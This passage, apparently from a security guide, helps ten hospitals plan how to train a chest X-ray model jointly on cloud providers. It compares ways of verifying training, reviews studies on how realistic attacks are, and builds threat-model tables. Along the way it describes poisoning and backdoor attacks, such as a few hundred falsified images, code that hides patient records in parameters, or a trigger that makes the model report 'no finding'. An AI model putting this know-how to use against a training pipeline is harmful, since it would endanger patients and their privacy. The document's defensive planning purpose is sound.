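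Rechecking 10% of steps added 4.4% to 14.9% to training time on language tasks, while training entirely on the protected processor took 8 to 9 times as long. Rechecking slowed training more on images. On a collection of small photographs, rechecking 2% of steps added 13% and rechecking 5% added 31%. If someone tampered with 50 steps, rechecking at these two rates would detect it about 64% and 92% of the time, respectively.

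Ge and colleagues accept that a cheat who alters fewer than 50 training steps may go undetected. In their tests, altering 50 steps improved accuracy by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the other, with no measurable rise in membership inference success. They conclude that a company seeking a better model has little reason to alter so few steps.

Their attacks aimed at accuracy, so that argument doesn't cover an attacker with a different goal, such as planting a backdoor. They also derive a worst case in which every altered step targets one person's record. For 100,000 X-rays and 20 altered steps out of 20,000, their formula allows the privacy parameter ε to grow about 6,300-fold, which would leave that patient with no privacy guarantee.

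The hospitals would have to trust the chip maker, and anyone who could forge an attestation report could also forge the certificate. The unprotected GPU also handles the images in readable form. If the hospitals can get protected GPUs, running the whole job on them covers every step and hides the images. In the recent measurements on language models, protected GPUs took about a tenth more time.

| Method | Who must be honest | Cost of checking | Attack that alters very few steps |
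|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating stretches at several providers (Jia and colleagues) | About six providers that don't collude | Extra training at every other provider | Caught only if it falls in a repeated stretch |
| VeriML (Zhao and colleagues) | The provider, once the checks are over | 12 to 17 seconds per proven step, for a tiny network | Usually missed |
| Training log (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues) | The checker | Storage, and repeating some steps | Usually missed, and the log may be forged |
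| Cryptographic proof of every step | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | About 1,000 times the training itself | Caught |
| Protected processor (Ge and colleagues) | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the processor | 4% to 15% more time on language tasks, 13% to 31% on images | Often missed |

### Faithful training on false data

All of these methods check whether the provider did what the hospitals ordered, so they do not detect problems in the order itself. If a member hospital has put 250 falsified X-rays into the pool, every honest provider that repeats the steps will reach the same corrupted parameters, every proof will be valid, and the protected processor will issue its certificate. The checks will also pass if the agreed program contains code that hides patient records in the parameters.

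The hospitals therefore need to inspect the images and the code before they fix the order. They can then record a hash of every image, as CalTrain does. If the model misreads an X-ray years later, the hospitals can use the log to find which steps used a suspect image, and retrain from the last model saved before the first of those steps.

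## Choosing which attacks to plan for, with a worked threat model

The ten hospitals don't have the resources to defend fully against every party that could harm them, so they have to decide which attacks are realistic. Some researchers argue that most published attacks assume a far stronger adversary than any real one. Others argue that hospitals can't wait for proof of attacks that would do great harm and leave few signs. Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides often have in mind attackers who control different amounts of data.

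### Do real attackers use research methods?

Many published attacks rely on gradients, which measure how a model's output would respond to a small change in each pixel or parameter. An attacker can use them to find the tiny change to an image that does the most damage. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that anyone does this outside a laboratory. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but searches returned only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

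They then examined a commercial system that detects phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords), partly by analysing screenshots. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of these, until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the image models. The attackers mostly used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping it (20).

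Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain how anyone made these pages. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would miss an attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. These attackers were also outsiders trying to get past a finished model, so their habits are weak evidence of what a cloud engineer or a member hospital would do, since either can interfere with training.

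Their review of 88 papers from leading security conferences is more useful to the hospitals. It found that 80% of the papers ran their experiments on standard test datasets and 27% didn't mention costs. Papers that do estimate cost often count the queries an attacker sends, which can be misleading. In one contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team of two needed only 320 queries but finished after 42 days, while a single contestant who used 608 queries finished in 12 days.

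Newer work supports the same conclusion but adds little evidence about training. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks that only query a model work less well against real cloud services than research papers suggest. Some of those papers claim over 95% success with fewer than 1,000 queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detection systems, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but its source is the 2022 paper.

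### Poisoning at the scale of a phone keyboard

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about federated learning. Leading attack papers assumed that an adversary controlled up to 25% of the participants. For Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, 25% would mean taking over 250 million phones.

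The researchers consider it realistic for an adversary to feed false data to 0.1% of phones, or to break into 0.01% of them and alter the model updates they send. At those levels, and with no defence, false data lowered a model's accuracy on small photographs from 86.6% to 85.1%, and altered updates lowered it to 82.9%. On shopping records, altered updates lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. Limiting the size of each update kept the drop in accuracy to about one percentage point or less.

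They also simulated 50 large institutions, such as banks or hospitals, and found that false data had no effect. They did not test an institution that alters its own updates, arguing that contracts and professionally run computer systems make this impractical.

This doesn't show that the ten hospitals' project is safe. In the simulation, the adversary controlled a small percentage of the customers or patients who supplied the data, not a whole institution. It also only tried to lower overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. The UK Biobank thefts show that contracts don't restrain everyone at an approved institution.

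### Turning percentages into parties

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the research assumptions with a survey of 271 people who work with AI, 15.5% of them in health care. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10% to 30%. But only 6.6% of the people surveyed said that outsiders could access their training data, and 4.7% said that outsiders could also submit inputs to the finished model, which an attacker usually needs to do to trigger a backdoor.

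Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six types of attack they studied can occur in practice, but that researchers tend to assume the attacker has too much access. They also found that 48.1% of those surveyed adapt models that someone else has trained, which gives attackers a less obvious route.

However, the survey asked about outsiders, and in pooled training the members, who have access by agreement, could also be attackers. The table shows how much one member controls if all contribute equally.

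| Setting | One participant's share | Participants needed to control 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard with a billion installations | One billionth | 100 million |
| Epic's Cosmos, 310 health systems | 0.3% | 31 |
| Truveta, 30 health systems | 3.3% | 3 |
| The ten hospitals | 10% | 1 |
| Two institutions | 50% | 1 |

An assumption that is absurd for phones can therefore be possible for hospitals. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake participant for every five genuine ones. That would mean 200 million fake phones for the keyboard, but only two fake hospitals for the group of ten, which is unlikely but imaginable.

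The table matters most for attacks that depend on the attacker's share of the data, such as contamination. But a backdoor may need only a few hundred examples however large the pool is, and one participant in any of the last four rows could supply them.

### Why rare attacks may still deserve money

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out stronger adversaries in future and that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to treating the results of such studies as a company's list of priorities. The hospitals still have reasons to keep some rare attacks on their own list. The lack of known backdoors is weak reassurance. Attacks get cheaper, as the TEE.fail team showed with its memory-tapping equipment, and some harm, such as the theft of X-rays, is permanent.

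Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a way to weigh rarity against harm. They define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and ask when a company should accept a less accurate model that resists attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the resistant model gives up. If attacks always fool the ordinary model and never the resistant one, and every error costs the same, the two models break even when

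z = A × p.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, a resistant model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should put other safeguards first, partly because training a resistant model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

They also acknowledge that an attacker's error can cost far more than an ordinary one. If it costs k times as much, the break-even point becomes

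z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

If only one X-ray in 100,000 carries a trigger, but each resulting error does 1,000 times the usual harm, z is 0.94 points, almost the same as before. Severity can therefore make up for rarity, but nobody knows p for a hidden backdoor.

The hospitals can avoid guessing p by working out how likely an attack must be for a defence to pay for itself. Suppose requiring a second person to approve code changes costs $5,000 over the project, and a planted backdoor would cause $20 million of harm. The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a backdoor by more than 1 in 4,000. Planners can still agree to adopt it even if they can't say whether the chance of a backdoor is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

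### Eight health-care scenarios

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue for planning ahead in medicine. They constructed eight attack scenarios from 41 security studies and rated their confidence in each. "High" would mean that studies relevant to health care directly support the scenario, "medium" that studies in related fields do, and "low" that the scenario is an uncertain extrapolation.

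| Scenario | Confidence | Estimated time to discovery | Priority for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider adds false images to a pneumonia detector's training data | Medium | 6–12 months | High |
| Insider biases the feedback that trains a clinical language model | Medium | 6–12 months | High |
| Insider fakes feedback to a system that schedules operations | Medium | 3–6 months | High |
| One institution corrupts a federated pathology model | Medium | Over a year | Critical |
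| Paid actors pose as patients and give false medical histories | Low | Over a year, or never | High |
| Insider alters past records of organ allocation | Low | 3–5 years | Critical |
| Insider alters past records of triage in a crisis | Low | Over a year | Critical |
| Attacker poisons a vendor's pretrained medical model | Medium | Over a year | Critical |

No scenario received a high confidence rating. Abtahi and colleagues state that the scenarios are "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents" and that the discovery times rest on expert judgment. A tender that cited "6 to 12 months" as a measured discovery time would misuse the paper. The researchers give harm heavy weight when setting priorities, and they rate two of the three low-confidence scenarios "critical" because lives are at stake.

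Some of the paper's claims go beyond this evidence. Its conclusion treats poisoning of clinical AI as inevitable, but eight constructed scenarios can't establish that. It also claims that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough regardless of dataset size, but this remains unproven for X-ray models. For medical imaging, the paper relies partly on BadNets, which used no medical images.

The paper's description of the attacker is more convincing. It assumes a radiology technician, data analyst or research coordinator who can alter the data they normally handle but can't access the training code or the machines, and every member hospital employs such people.

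The fake-patient scenario is much less relevant to the ten hospitals. It involves 200 to 500 actors over 12 to 18 months, at $100 to $400 each, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total. An attacker who could bribe one technician would spend less. Actors also can't fake a diseased lung, though they can invent a medical history.

As a defence, Abtahi and colleagues propose running models from different vendors, and older versions of the same model, side by side. Staff would investigate if the models began to disagree more often about a particular group of patients. Nobody has tested this against poisoning in a clinic, and Abtahi also led the earlier paper that introduced the method. The ten hospitals could try a cheap version in which each keeps a model trained only on its own images and looks for groups of patients on which the pooled model disagrees with it.

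### Ranking the attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend estimating an attack's likelihood from what it would cost the attacker and what the attacker would gain. The defender then combines likelihood with damage to get the risk, and pays for a defence only if the risk justifies the expense. For the ten hospitals, this suggests judging each attack by six criteria: the access it needs, its cost, the attacker's gain, the chance that someone notices, the harm, and whether it has happened before.

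Access comes first because a party without the access an attack needs can be ruled out, unless it could steal or buy that access. The money and effort the attack takes, the attacker's gain and the chance of discovery then give a rough idea of how likely the attack is. Past incidents should raise an attack's rank, but a lack of incidents should lower it only if someone would probably have noticed them.

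The hospitals should also ask whether the same party could reach its goal with an easier attack. A provider that can copy every X-ray has no reason to run membership inference to learn who is in the pool. If confidential computing prevents that copying, harder attacks such as tapping the memory become worth considering. The ranking of attacks therefore changes whenever the hospitals add a protection.

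The table applies these criteria to an ordinary cloud, starting with the attacks that most need a defence.

| Attack | Who has the access | Cost and gain | Chance of discovery | Harm | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying images through a valid account | Staff, analysts, password thieves | Cheap; resale or ransom | Moderate, often only when data go on sale | High and permanent | Yes, repeatedly |
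| Backdoor from a few hundred false images | Staff at any member, or an intruder there | An afternoon's work; revenge or sabotage | Good with image checks, poor without | High | In experiments |
| Hiding records in the model | Code supplier | Some skill; images for a rival model | Low without code review | High and permanent | In experiments |
| Backdoor in the parameters or random numbers | Provider's engineer, or an intruder | Some skill; a bribe or revenge | Very low | High | In experiments |
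| Finding a patient through the model | Every member | Some computing; one fact about one person | Very low | Usually low | In experiments |
| Skipping part of the training | Provider | Saves money | Good if someone rechecks steps | Low to moderate | No known case |

Different hospitals may reasonably order the middle rows differently. Membership inference would move near the top if the pool came from an addiction clinic.

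### The ten hospitals' threat model

The hospitals want to protect their patients' privacy and the accuracy of the model's readings. Availability matters less because each hospital keeps its original images and could train again elsewhere. They assume the following about the other parties:

- The provider as a company is covert, with little chance that the hospitals would catch it by themselves.
- Its individual staff, and anyone who steals a password, are malicious.
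- Up to two member hospitals may send false images, through fraud, a hacked account or a mistake, and may work together.
- An outside code supplier may be malicious.
- Analysts follow the rules in general, but one may lend someone a login.
- The provider may collude with one member.

The table compares three arrangements. The first is an ordinary cloud with the usual health-data contract, security certificates and encryption of stored files. The second is a confidential cloud that uses protected processors and GPUs, and the hospitals check the attestation reports themselves. The third divides the computation between two providers with different owners, using a protocol that detects cheating servers. In the second and third, an independent reviewer has checked the training code. In all three, all ten hospitals receive the finished model.

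| Party and attack | Ordinary compliant cloud | Confidential computing | Two separate servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's engineer or password thief copies images | In scope: one account may reach everything | Nearly closed: needs a software flaw | Closed, unless the account reaches both servers |
| Provider copies images as company policy | In scope: reputation deters it, but discovery is unlikely | Reduced: needs a physical attack or a software flaw | Closed, unless the two providers collude |
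| Government orders the provider to hand over images | In scope: the provider may have to obey | Reduced: the provider has no readable copy | Closed, unless it has power over both providers |
| Another cloud customer breaks in | In scope: researchers have shown such flaws | Nearly closed: must also defeat the chip's protection | Closed, unless it breaks into both |
| Provider or its engineer plants a backdoor | In scope: tests of the finished model miss it | Closed if the reports cover the code and random numbers; a forged report reopens it | Closed, unless both servers cheat together |
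| Provider skips training | In scope, low priority | Closed, unless it forges a report | Closed, unless both servers cheat together |
| Code supplier hides records or a backdoor | In scope: its code touches every image | Open: depends on the review | Open: depends on the review |
| Member sends false images | In scope: a few hundred may be enough | Open, and harder to inspect | Open, and harder to inspect |
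| Member looks for patients, or a rival's patient mix, in the model | In scope: every member has the file | Open | Open |
| Analyst takes out records | In scope once accounts exist | Open: a valid login still works | Reduced: analysts see only agreed results |
| Outsider queries the model | Out of scope while only the hospitals use it | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Provider stops the job or loses the data | In scope, low priority: hospitals keep the originals | Unchanged | Worse: either server can stop the job |

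Confidential computing and splitting the computation both change the first six rows, which all concern whoever runs the machines. Splitting the computation also limits what analysts can see. Neither method keeps out false images, catches hostile code the reviewer missed, or limits what the finished model reveals.

The fifth row depends on an assumption that doesn't hold for the managed service the hospitals bought, because the provider writes the training code. To make it hold, the hospitals would have to use public training software or have an outsider review the provider's code.

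The last column is mostly theoretical for this project, because training a full-sized X-ray model this way would be too slow.

The table deliberately leaves out two threats. A thief who breaks into one hospital's archive could steal its X-rays, but that hospital would face the same danger without the pool. Someone who bribes a radiologist to misread images doesn't need the model. A good threat model lists such exclusions with the reasons for them, so that readers can challenge them.

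### Measures for a modest budget

With limited money, the hospitals should start with the attacks that no choice of cloud arrangement will prevent. A radiologist can check 100 random images from each hospital, which would take a total of about 17 hours at a minute per image. Someone should also count the examples of each finding that each hospital contributed, search for near-identical images, and test the finished model separately on each hospital and scanner.

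The institutions should choose widely used training software, avoid pretrained models of unknown origin, and have someone other than the supplier read any project-specific code. They should postpone analyst accounts until staff are available to check every file that leaves the platform. The contract should require the deletion of old copies and written notice within days of any suspected intrusion.

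The hospitals should next pay for protected machines, which slow training only modestly. If the provider doesn't offer them, the hospitals should ask for machines that no other customer uses and for a second person to approve code changes. They should also supply the random numbers and recheck about 60 randomly chosen training steps and the last stretch of training.

Radiologists should also keep reading every X-ray themselves. Raff and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model, like this one, before more expensive technical ones. A trigger that makes the model report "no finding" does much less harm if a radiologist looks at the image anyway, though a busy radiologist may come to rely on the model.

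Under this plan, a member could still test whether a known patient was in the pool, and a provider determined to read the images could still attack its own hardware. These risks seem acceptable for a model that assists radiologists and is trained on general chest X-rays.

### Measures for a high-stakes project

A project can be high-stakes because errors are dangerous or because the data are unusually sensitive, and the two call for different spending.

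If the model will clear normal X-rays without a doctor, accuracy comes first. Checking 180 images per hospital instead of 100 raises the chance of catching a hospital with 250 altered images to about 99%. To have a 95% chance of catching one with only 50, a radiologist would need to check about 600 per hospital, or 100 hours of work in all at a minute each. The hospitals should also:

- pay for an independent review of all the training code;
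- generate the random numbers jointly, so that no single party chooses them;
- use protected machines in a data centre run by a company with no other role in the project, and name the accepted processors in the contract;
- keep saved versions of the model and a hash of every image, so that they can find a bad contribution and retrain without it.

If the records come from clinics where a patient's presence in the data reveals a diagnosis, the hospitals should do more to limit what the model reveals. They could use differential privacy with an ε of 1 or less for each patient, not each image. This could reduce accuracy more than the per-image protection that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested on chest X-rays, so the hospitals should check the model's scores, especially on rare findings, before accepting it. They could also keep the model on a server that returns only a label and limits queries,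 and admit new members in groups. If they need only statistics or a small model, dividing the computation between two providers becomes realistic.

A project with both problems needs both sets of measures. If those measures leave the private model too inaccurate to use without a doctor, the hospitals should keep a doctor involved.

### Questions for a paper or tender

Terms such as "black-box" and "access" aren't precise enough to judge a threat model by. Apruzzese and colleagues found that some papers used "white-box" for an attacker who knows the training data, while others used it for one who doesn't. They recommend stating, for every component of the system, whether the attacker can read it, change it or do neither. A hospital can ask a bidder the same thing, along with these questions:

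- **Whom does the design trust, and with what?** The answer should name the provider, its staff, the chip maker, the code supplier, the members, and whoever checks the attestation reports. "The cloud is secure" is not an answer.
- **Who might collude?** If the design fails when two parties cooperate, the bidder should name them, say who owns them, and explain what each would lose.
- **How much data does the attacker control?** The answer should give both a percentage and a number of examples. The hospitals can then convert these into a number of members.
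- **What can the defender see?** Some defences need readable images, the model's parameters, a clean dataset, or examples that contain the trigger. The bidder should say which of these the hospitals would have.
- **What would the attack cost, and is there an easier way?** The estimate should include working time and expertise as well as queries or computing.
- **How close were the tests to this project?** Results on small photographs may not hold for full-sized X-rays, and average accuracy can hide failures on rare findings or on one hospital's scanner.
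- **How would anyone find out?** The bidder should say which log, test or person would reveal each kind of misuse, and how soon. If the answer is that the provider would report it, the hospitals still have no way to detect misuse by the provider itself.
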